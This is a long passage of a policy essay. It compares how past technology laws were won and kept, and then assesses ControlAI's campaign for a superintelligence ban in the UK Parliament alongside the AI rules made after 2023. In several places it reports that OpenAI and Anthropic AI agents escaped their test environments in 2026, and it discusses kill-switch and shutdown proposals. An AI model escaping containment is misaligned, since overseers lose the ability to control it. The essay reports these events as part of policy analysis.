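The EU's GM law has started to loosen for newer techniques. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law covered plants made by gene editing, which can alter a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. The European Commission proposed an exemption in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones. Seed companies could argue that a new technique belonged outside the old law without having to defeat the law itself. An AI law that defines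 advanced AI by the computing power used in training could similarly become less effective if developers found another way to achieve the same abilities.

### Human embryo research in the United Kingdom

The birth of Louise Brown in England in July 1978 showed that in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) could work, and raised the question of what scientists might do with embryos in a laboratory. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. In July 1984 her committee recommended that Parliament allow research on embryos up to 14 days old, with a licence from a new regulator.

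In February 1985, British MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned research on human embryos, but opponents blocked it by using up the time available for debate. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing body, and scientists, patients and sympathetic politicians founded a campaign group called Progress. In April 1990, party leaders let MPs vote as they wished, and the Commons backed the research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the regulator it created began work in 1991.

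Parliament allowed research for more purposes in 2001 and revised the Act in 2008, but kept the 14-day limit. The regulator also survived a 2010 government plan to abolish it. The Act met the first condition unusually well because patients wanted treatment, scientists wanted legal certainty, and clinics gained public trust in return for the fees they paid the regulator.

If Parliament had legislated at the height of the alarm in 1985, it would probably have banned the research. The five-year delay gave supporters of the research time to organise. Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence may see this as a reason to hurry, but it also shows that early votes can be a poor guide to the law a legislature eventually passes.

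### The Big Ask

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 set a legal target for cutting greenhouse gases, with five-year limits called carbon budgets and an independent committee to advise on them. Carter and Childs describe the campaign behind it in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, which makes it the best documented of these cases. Childs helped run the campaign, but the account also draws on interviews with politicians and officials.

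The campaign for a British climate law began in late 2004 with a conversation at the London office of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group. Bryony Worthington, who worked on climate policy there, had noticed that British emissions had stopped falling while the government kept publishing strategies to cut them. A target for a single distant year let ministers put off action, and a country could meet it despite polluting heavily in the years before. Worthington wanted limits on the total emitted in each period. Colleagues turned the idea into a two-page bill requiring cuts of 3% every year, annual reports to Parliament, and deductions from ministers' pay for repeated failure.

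The bill left open how to make the cuts. Friends of the Earth deliberately did not reject nuclear power, because a quarrel about it could have split potential supporters. Other environmental groups still declined to join at first, so Friends of the Earth shut down many of its own campaigns and went ahead without those groups.

Three MPs from different parties presented the bill on 7 April 2005, and the Big Ask campaign opened on 25 May with the singer Thom Yorke of Radiohead. Supporters asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition used to draw attention to an issue. Signing one is a small commitment, as lgonza and a co-author point out when comparing the campaign with ControlAI's. More than 200 MPs had signed by July. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, rejected the need for a law.

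Party competition then changed the government's position. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to soften the party's image. Within weeks Gordon Brown, the Labour chancellor who hoped to be the next prime minister, invited environmental groups to Downing Street and urged them to mobilise the public so that the government could act more easily. On 1 September 2006 Cameron appeared beside the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill. David Miliband, the environment secretary, said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." On 12 October he promised legislation.

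The government formally announced its bill in the Queen's Speech on 15 November 2006, 18 months after the launch. By then, 412 of the 646 MPs had signed the motion, and about 130,000 people had asked their MP to support the campaign. By 2008, nearly 200,000 people had done so, according to Friends of the Earth's *The Big Ask*.

Campaigners found that about 200 postcards seemed to be enough to get an MP to sign. The 130,000 requests averaged 201 per constituency, so the campaign had roughly enough, and local groups tried to spread them across constituencies. But the postcards may not have caused MPs to sign, because constituencies with many environmentalists would have sent more postcards and may also have elected MPs who were readier to sign.

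Two more years of work made the bill stronger. The government had proposed a 60% cut in emissions by 2050. In June 2008 more than 80 Labour MPs called for 80%, and on 16 October, after the new climate committee recommended the same figure, the government agreed. It also conceded that the law should cover aviation and shipping, although ministers did not fully count international flights and voyages until the carbon budget for 2033 to 2037. Friends of the Earth failed to get binding annual targets, which Miliband thought ministers could miss because of a cold winter. On 28 October 2008 MPs approved the bill by 463 votes to 3.

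The campaign is good evidence that public pressure can help produce a strong law, but it is less informative about awareness. 73% of people already thought the government was doing too little about climate change, according to a poll that Friends of the Earth published at the launch. The campaign gave them something specific to ask for, at a time when rival politicians wanted green credentials. Carter and Childs also credit the government's worsening record on emissions, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and the Stern report on the economic costs of climate change. The bill cost voters nothing straight away, and some energy companies had asked for annual targets so they could plan investments.

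Copies of the campaign did less well abroad. Hungarian campaigners won the support of a parliamentary committee and more than 400 civil society groups. But the fossil fuel industry strongly opposed their climate bill, and the government dropped it just before the 2010 election. The financial crisis had pushed climate change down the agenda, and writing to individual MPs worked less well in countries where people vote for party lists. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden later passed climate laws of varying strength, though Carter and Childs did not examine how much the campaigns in those countries contributed.

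### The pledge to repeal the Climate Change Act

Friends of the Earth never followed the Big Ask with an equally successful campaign, and public interest in the environment fell after the financial crisis. But the Act remained in force, and in 2019 a Conservative government used it to set a stricter target of net zero emissions by 2050. Net zero means that the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emitted.

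That agreement between the parties has since ended. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal the Act if her party wins a majority at the next general election, a pledge that Ward (2025) criticises in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. In July 2026 she said that anyone who still believed in net zero targets could not stand as a Conservative candidate, according to Left Foot Forward's *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026). She had supported the 2050 target when the party was in government.

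The Act still works as its designers intended. It requires ministers to set each carbon budget on a strict timetable. In June 2026 the Labour government proposed cutting emissions to 87% below their 1990 level for 2038 to 2042, Beament reports in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*. MPs approved the budget comfortably despite opposition from the Conservatives and Reform UK, according to Holder in *'A decisive moment'*. The timetable keeps the Act in use even when the public is not interested, but it also gives opponents regular chances to attack it.

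Later in 2026 the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie planned to ask the Commons to abolish both the Act and its committee, but the party cancelled the attempt the night before. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who opposed the plan, suggests in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that the party cancelled because Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary and the procedure was meant for backbenchers.

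Defenders of the Act are again using the methods that helped create it. The Climate Coalition's *Defend the Climate Change Act* asks people to write to their MPs, and an early day motion in the UK Parliament condemns the repeal plan. The Act also has supporters with a financial interest in it. The CBI, a business lobby, responded to the new carbon budget by calling clear, consistent targets critical for private investment. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* (2026) reports more than £90 billion of private clean-energy investment announced since July 2024, though not all of it depends on the Act.

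The Act is still in force as of December 2026, 18 years after it passed, so it qualifies as durable legislation. It met the first four conditions for most of that time but no longer meets the third or fifth. The 463 votes for it in 2008 reflected what each party leader needed then, and the near-unanimous result did not bind their successors. If the Conservatives win the next general election, which isn't due until 2029, a simple majority in Parliament could repeal the Act, though the businesses that invested because of it would be an important obstacle.

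### Comparing the four cases

| | Recombinant DNA (US) | GM crops (EU) | Embryo research (UK) | Climate Change Act (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Intense, 1974–77 | High from 1996 | Recurring, 1978–90 | High, 2005–08 |
| Trigger | Scientists' own warning | Beef scandal, then GM soya imports | First IVF birth | Missed targets and party rivalry |
| Organised support | Local critics; scientists opposed federal law | Environmental groups, shops, some farmers | Scientists, doctors, patients | Friends of the Earth, other groups, some businesses |
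| Law | Local rules and NIH guidelines, no federal act | Laws of 1990, 2001 and 2003 | Act of 1990 with a regulator | Act of 2008 with an advisory committee |
| Standing | Guidelines much relaxed, but kept | Strict for older methods, looser for gene editing | Revised, 14-day limit kept | In force, with a repeal pledge |

None of these laws or guidelines followed a disaster caused by the technology, which is some comfort to campaigners who hope to act before an AI catastrophe. Three of the four began with something people could easily see or imagine, such as a baby or a shipment of soya. In every case, experts had a proposal ready or had years to write one. None of the four stopped a powerful industry from building its main product, whereas a ban on superintelligence would. The EU's rules on GM crops came closest, but the companies they hurt most were largely American.

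### The campaigns that people forget

These four cases are well known because something lasting came of them, which makes them a poor sample. If 100 campaigns each had a draft bill, celebrity supporters and thousands of letters, and five of them won a lasting law, historians would study those five. They would find the same three features in each, even though the 95 failed campaigns had them too.

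Friends of the Earth had used the same approach for earlier bills on home energy and road traffic, with much less success. Few people outside the organisation remember those campaigns, but it learned from them to seek a government bill instead of a backbencher's. By October 2006, only three other early day motions had ever attracted more than 400 signatures. Checking whether any of those led to a law would better show how much MPs' signatures matter than studying the Big Ask again.

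## Campaigns that brief politicians directly

ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament is a fairer test than campaigns that historians chose because they had won, since nobody knows yet how it will end. It also follows the awareness view closely. A few people with no contacts in Parliament told one politician after another that AI might cause human extinction, and asked each for public support. By May 2026, 125 politicians had given it, but seven months later Britain still had no law on advanced AI.

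### The case for telling politicians

ControlAI describes its strategy as a bet on common knowledge. A danger is common knowledge in Parliament when members know about it and know that their colleagues do too. An MP who privately fears superintelligence may say nothing until other MPs have spoken, because they worry about sounding eccentric. In García Martínez's words, "before the problem can be addressed, it first needs to become common knowledge." The early work is slow, but each supporter should make the next one easier to recruit.

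Andrea Miotti also argues that preventing superintelligence would take money, diplomatic leverage and years of effort, and that "only deep awareness" of the danger could justify all this to a government. Countries without real conviction would give up when the economy or the politics changed. If so, the objection that attention fades too soon applies only to shallow attention.

The advocate who writes as Mass_Driver goes further in a series of posts that includes *We're Not Advertising Enough*, which García Martínez quotes at length. Mass_Driver estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the field had its priorities backwards. AI developers have private incentives to take risks, and a law might change those incentives, but another paper would not. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024.

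García Martínez agrees that advocacy needs more money but puts less weight on the ratio. That seems right, because a ratio doesn't show where the next person would do the most good. Advocates also depend on research. García Martínez describes lawmakers' policy questions that took ControlAI months to think through, and Kingdon's theory suggests that an alarmed legislature does little without a workable bill. Still, an MP with a handful of staff is unlikely to look for a technical paper, so somebody has to bring its conclusions to the MP.

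Mass_Driver's argument doesn't fit well with the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle. If the core problem is the companies' incentives, informing politicians helps only when they are then willing to overrule the companies.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI started contacting British parliamentarians in the autumn of 2024. About three of its staff asked for meetings with members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At each meeting they explained the risk of extinction, then asked the politician to sign a short statement. They encouraged those who signed to speak publicly, for example in a newspaper article, and finally to act in Parliament by securing a debate or proposing a law.

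The statement says that leading scientists and company heads have called extinction risk from AI a global priority, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security although specialised AI brings benefits, and that the UK should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It does not ask for a ban. The promise of regulation was Labour's own. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) reports that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said on 26 July 2024 that the government remained committed to AI legislation. A Labour MP could therefore sign without opposing the government's stated plans.

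By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords and 22% for members of the other legislatures. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange.

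The campaign had 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, according to lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 48.5% of politicians who had not given their support before a meeting signed after it.

That rate can't account for all the signatures. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, some of them follow-ups. Even if all had been first briefings, a 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatures, leaving roughly 47 people who signed without a meeting or before it began. Emails from the public explain only a few of these. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings produced about one signature for every two held.

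Many of the others probably signed because a colleague had, as the common-knowledge theory predicts. Some also knew the subject already. ControlAI lists among its supporters Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. ControlAI gave them an occasion to speak up together, but they were almost certainly aware of AI's dangers before that.

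It is doubtful that the campaign is still gaining support at the same pace. It gained almost eight signatories a month up to May, a rate that would have added about 30 more by September. But Fortune still gave the total as "more than 125" in late July, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote of "over 125" when he announced a bill in September. Either sign-ups slowed or ControlAI stopped updating the figure while it worked on the bill.

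### How far the signatures are from a majority

The 93 signatories were split almost equally, so about 47 were MPs. That is 7% of the House of Commons's 650 members, and a majority of 326 would require about 280 more. At the campaign's average pace of three MPs a month, reaching a majority would take about eight years. The next general election is due by 2029 and will remove some of the signatories. The Conservative Environment Network, a group for Conservative MPs, shrank from more than 130 members to 49 after the 2024 election.

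If ControlAI briefed every MP and 48.5% of them signed, it would have 315 signatures, 11 short of a majority. The real figure would probably be lower, since MPs who accept a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be more open to the argument than those who decline. Ministers would also find it hard to sign, because they have to support the government's position in public.

Counting supporters towards a majority of 326 MPs is a poor guide to how British laws usually pass, because the government controls most of the Commons' time and can normally rely on its own MPs. A campaign can therefore win by convincing a few ministers that a bill would be popular or that refusing one would be embarrassing, as the Big Ask did. Signatures from a majority of MPs would not guarantee a law either, because signing a statement is easier than voting against one's party.

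### Eight other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI's campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient they found in recent British political history. They compared it with eight others, all fairly successful. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They declare this conflict of interest and invite criticism.

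Five of the eight are hard to compare with ControlAI. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, but not MPs. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity that has been working for 40 years, counts members of the parliamentary groups it supports. The Conservative Environment Network asks MPs only to accept some broad principles. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group was itself a group of MPs, and over three years it gathered about 50 signatories for letters against climate policies.

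Counting only MPs makes the remaining three easier to compare:

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement on AI | About 47 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
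| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 18 months | 23 | 10–20 |

On this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. It looks faster in lgonza's comparison, at 7.8 recruits a month, because that figure also counts peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI also recruited the fewest MPs per member of parliamentary staff, though the other campaigns had help from many volunteers or a sympathetic press.

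lgonza's best argument is that ControlAI started from much further back. Parliament had already set a net zero target when Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge existed. When ControlAI began, Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, was the only sitting legislator anywhere known to have signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. To go from almost nobody to 47 MPs is impressive. The comparison is less convincing where it rates signing ControlAI's statement as a bigger commitment than signing the Big Ask's motion. The motion called for a specific new law that the government opposed, while the statement asks the government to keep a promise.

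### Industry meetings with ministers

AI companies and their allies were meeting ministers while ControlAI was meeting backbenchers. lgonza and a co-author used official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025 to count ministerial meetings about AI. They found 530 with the industry or its allies and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the 530, or about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

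These figures aren't directly comparable, as lgonza acknowledges. ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, and it has also briefed officials in the prime minister's office. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies that might build data centers or run public services. But the count also leaves out informal contact and meetings with special advisers, where companies probably have an advantage too.

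Access on this scale fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. It is a particular problem for ControlAI because ministers, not backbenchers, decide whether to introduce a government bill. A few hundred signatures might make up for ControlAI's lack of regular access to ministers, but only if ministers think that refusing would hurt them politically.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

The campaign's first visible results in Parliament were two short debates in January 2026. The first, which Lord Fairfax opened on 8 January, began from a warning by MI5, the domestic security service. One speaker urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, stop anyone developing it in Britain, and seek an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

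Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support and asked about plans for an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament records ten speakers before the minister replied, five of whom supported a moratorium or prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, with Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought it unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and wanted the government to consult on regulation, including whether to compel companies to open their models for safety testing. Lord Patel did not think a moratorium would work either. Lord Markham was more worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West stopped alone. Lord Stevenson wanted the minister to confirm that the government would not suppress the development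 of superintelligence.

Almost none of the doubters disputed that superintelligence could be dangerous. Lord Markham accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%, and Lord Patel shared the fear that superintelligent AI would develop weapons beyond human control. They disagreed with Lord Hunt mainly about whether other countries would comply. Briefing them again on extinction risk would not resolve that disagreement, but a credible plan for checking compliance might. So the research that Mass_Driver wants less of may become more valuable once politicians know about the danger.

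The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point where people use it, and that the AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 models. She would not speculate about further legislation.

### The kill switch amendment

On 18 March 2026 a group of MPs led by Sobel proposed an amendment, known as NC12, to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

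The text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves power to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Three things would have to be true:

1. something had compromised an important computer network;
2. an AI system had caused this or contributed to it;
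3. the result was likely to be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the data center's operator could have gone to the High Court. Data centers would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would have reported every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

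The amendment was narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. It covered AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a company's test environment, as happened that summer, might have fallen outside it. The amendment would also have given ministers no control over data centers in the United States, where the leading American companies run many of their systems.

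MPs debated it on 16 June. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, said that the government must be able to switch off dangerous systems and currently could not. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government give orders to organisations it covered when a compromised network threatened national security. Such an order could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. Sobel asked for a meeting to discuss the matter further.

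MPs never voted on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three other amendments that MPs rejected that day, by margins of between 84 and 178 votes, before passing the bill. In September, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar shutdown power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Even if peers agreed to it, the government could use its Commons majority to remove it.

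### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced a much stronger bill, written by ControlAI, on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK, and restrict work that might lead to it. It would also create new crimes punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition of superintelligent AI, which covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace, circumvent or "render ineffective" the human authorities concerned. A system good enough at hacking government networks might meet this definition without exceeding human ability in most areas. The definition should be easier to defend in a security debate than one based on intelligence, but a court might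 find it hard to apply before any damage had happened.

The government declined to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers did not think the bill was the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures on risks to national security. Without government support, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an individual MP, and such bills get so little parliamentary time that they rarely pass without the government's help.

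Sobel had more limited hopes, writing that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep." A bill can do that without passing. The Big Ask also began with a backbench bill that did not become law, and the government introduced its own version two years later. But by then the main opposition party was demanding a climate law, whereas no large British party has adopted a ban on superintelligence as policy.

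### Burnham's speech

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his warning that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

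The control of AI is now on the British government's agenda by Kingdon's definition, because a prime minister who chairs a committee on a problem is giving it serious attention. A parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

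The campaigners had made part of the argument for this order themselves. Lord Hunt and Sobel both pressed for an international agreement, since a ban in one country would not stop a company from building superintelligence in another. A government that would rather not legislate can agree with them and wait for other countries. The government may be sincere in waiting, but it has still not kept Labour's promise of July 2024, which ControlAI's statement asked it to deliver.

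### How much the campaign caused

ControlAI's influence is clearest in Sobel's bill, which it drafted, and NC12, which it helped to draft. Without ControlAI, both would probably have looked different or not existed. It also had some influence on the debates, since two of the speakers on 29 January thanked it. Its effect on the government is much harder to establish.

| Date in 2026 | What campaigners had done | The government's position |
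|---|---|---|
| January | Two Lords debates | No commitment to legislate |
| May | 125 signatures | Regulate AI where people use it, with new powers over chatbots |
| June | NC12 | The cyber security bill already gives enough power |
| September | Sobel's bill | Not the right approach, but exploring narrower measures |
| November | The same bill and coalition | International principles first, then perhaps a law |

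The government's answer barely changed between January and June, although the campaign had grown from nothing to 125 signatures. It began to change after July, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments, and Burnham had become prime minister. Within weeks of taking office, he appointed an AI minister who attends Cabinet, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). That timing favours the view that events, or at least a change of leader, decide whether policy changes.

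Other shocks before the summer would have given British ministers reason to worry even if they had never heard from ControlAI. Ward told MPs in June that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that the Trump administration had just stopped people outside the United States from using it. García Martínez also mentions fake sexual images made with AI, which led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate.

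Others were pressing for legislation too. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes secured a debate in June on the case for an AI bill covering every sector, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee had recommended eight years earlier that people think carefully about AI in advance, on the model of Mary Warnock's embryo inquiry.

Incidents don't become political by themselves, however. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who speaks for ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed she had to scroll far down the news to find reports of the OpenAI escape. In Birkland's theory, organised groups play an important part after an accident, and ControlAI had a remedy ready. Sobel introduced a complete bill less than two months after the escapes, which would have been difficult if ControlAI had only begun drafting in July. The campaign probably made Parliament respond faster to the summer's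 events, but the events themselves probably did more to change the government's tone.

Interviews with ministers and officials, like those Carter and Childs drew on for the Big Ask, could test this, but nobody seems to have published any about Burnham's decision. Knowing when each MP signed would also help. If MPs who signed before July went on to ask more questions about the escapes than similar MPs who had not signed, the briefings probably prepared them.

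At least one supporter of the campaign wants more than restraint. Berger told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat.

### Canada, the United States and a different method

The approach has also produced quick results in Canada. One ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held several hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti credits ControlAI's work for the hearings and testified, as did staff from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. A hearing puts warnings on the official record and before members who might amend a bill, but Canada has not banned superintelligence either.

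In the United States, ControlAI's staff, equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees, met 18 of the 535 voting members of Congress (about 3%) and the staff of more than 90 offices (roughly 17%) over a similar period. By the autumn, members had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and the Sanders and Casar bill, which the Los Angeles Times considered unlikely to pass. ControlAI says it works with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's. But it had so few staff in Washington, and there were so many American news stories about AI that summer, that it is hard to give its briefings much credit for the bills in Congress.

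The Future of Life Institute instead gathers well-known supporters in public before asking politicians to act. It organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. By January 2026, some 800 prominent people and more than 100,000 others had signed, according to Baroness Foster in the second Lords debate. A public statement reaches far more people than private meetings, but it doesn't give an MP anyone to question or a bill to introduce. The two methods seem to work best together. Foster, who thanked ControlAI for its help, used the Institute's statement as evidence that support for a ban was growing around the world.

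## What became of AI rules made after the attention of 2023

It is too early to know whether ControlAI's campaign will produce a lasting law. The surge of attention in 2023 is a better test, because governments have had three years to act on it. That year, advanced AI went from a specialist subject to one that presidents and prime ministers discussed in public, and rules followed in Washington, Brussels and several American states. By December 2026, the main executive order was no longer in force. The main statutes had survived in some form, but the American ones were weaker than their sponsors had first proposed.

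### The surge

The attention of 2023 began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, but no company paused. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm.

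Stanford University's AI Index counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2023, up 74% from 1,247 in 2022. The US Senate held nine private forums on AI that autumn, but they led to no law on advanced AI.

The counts can't separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT, which would have made AI famous without any campaign. The rules themselves are more informative, because several of them deal with mass deaths caused by the largest models, a danger the letters warned about but new ChatGPT users were unlikely to complain about.

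More Americans told Pew in 2026 than in 2023 that they had heard a lot about AI, so public attention did not fade. The years since 2023 can therefore show whether AI rules survive lobbying and a change of president, but not what happens to them when the public loses interest.

The Bletchley summit produced nothing binding. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the event's title no longer included "safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain's promised AI bill never appeared. But the testing institute that Britain founded around the time of Bletchley still examines new models, although it has no statute of its own.

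### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule but had not finished it.

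The government's testing office and the figure of 10²⁶ both outlived the order. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has agreements with AI companies to evaluate their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, but the companies take part voluntarily. Legislators in California and New York later used the 10²⁶ figure to decide which models their laws would cover.

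### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no duties for the makers of general-purpose models. National governments added some in a draft of 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so the idea predated the surge in public attention. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. The compromise that followed kept the binding rules but put the heaviest duties on the most powerful models.

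The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reports that providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also notify the Commission and keep those models safe and secure, and that models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address.

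Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate these companies and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal questions later that month. Some were about safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Officially, the Commission had only requested information by 4 December, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps within weeks.

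The EU delayed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or sets insurance prices, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force and moved it to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys is now August 2028. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. It advises companies not to count on a further extension because the new dates are fixed, although the original date was fixed too.

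The delay may not settle the argument over the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", so critics who want a looser law still have reason to press for one. The same amendments also extended the Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

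The EU postponed its rules on everyday uses of AI but kept to its timetable for rules on the most capable models, the subject of the 2023 warnings. It is less certain that the EU can enforce the rules on those models. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the 140 staff in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

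### California's second attempt

California's SB 1047 had an unusually direct link to the events of 2023, because the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm helped sponsor it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not they were used for anything dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

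Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year after the veto he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It leaves out the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, so a company largely decides for itself how careful its plan is.

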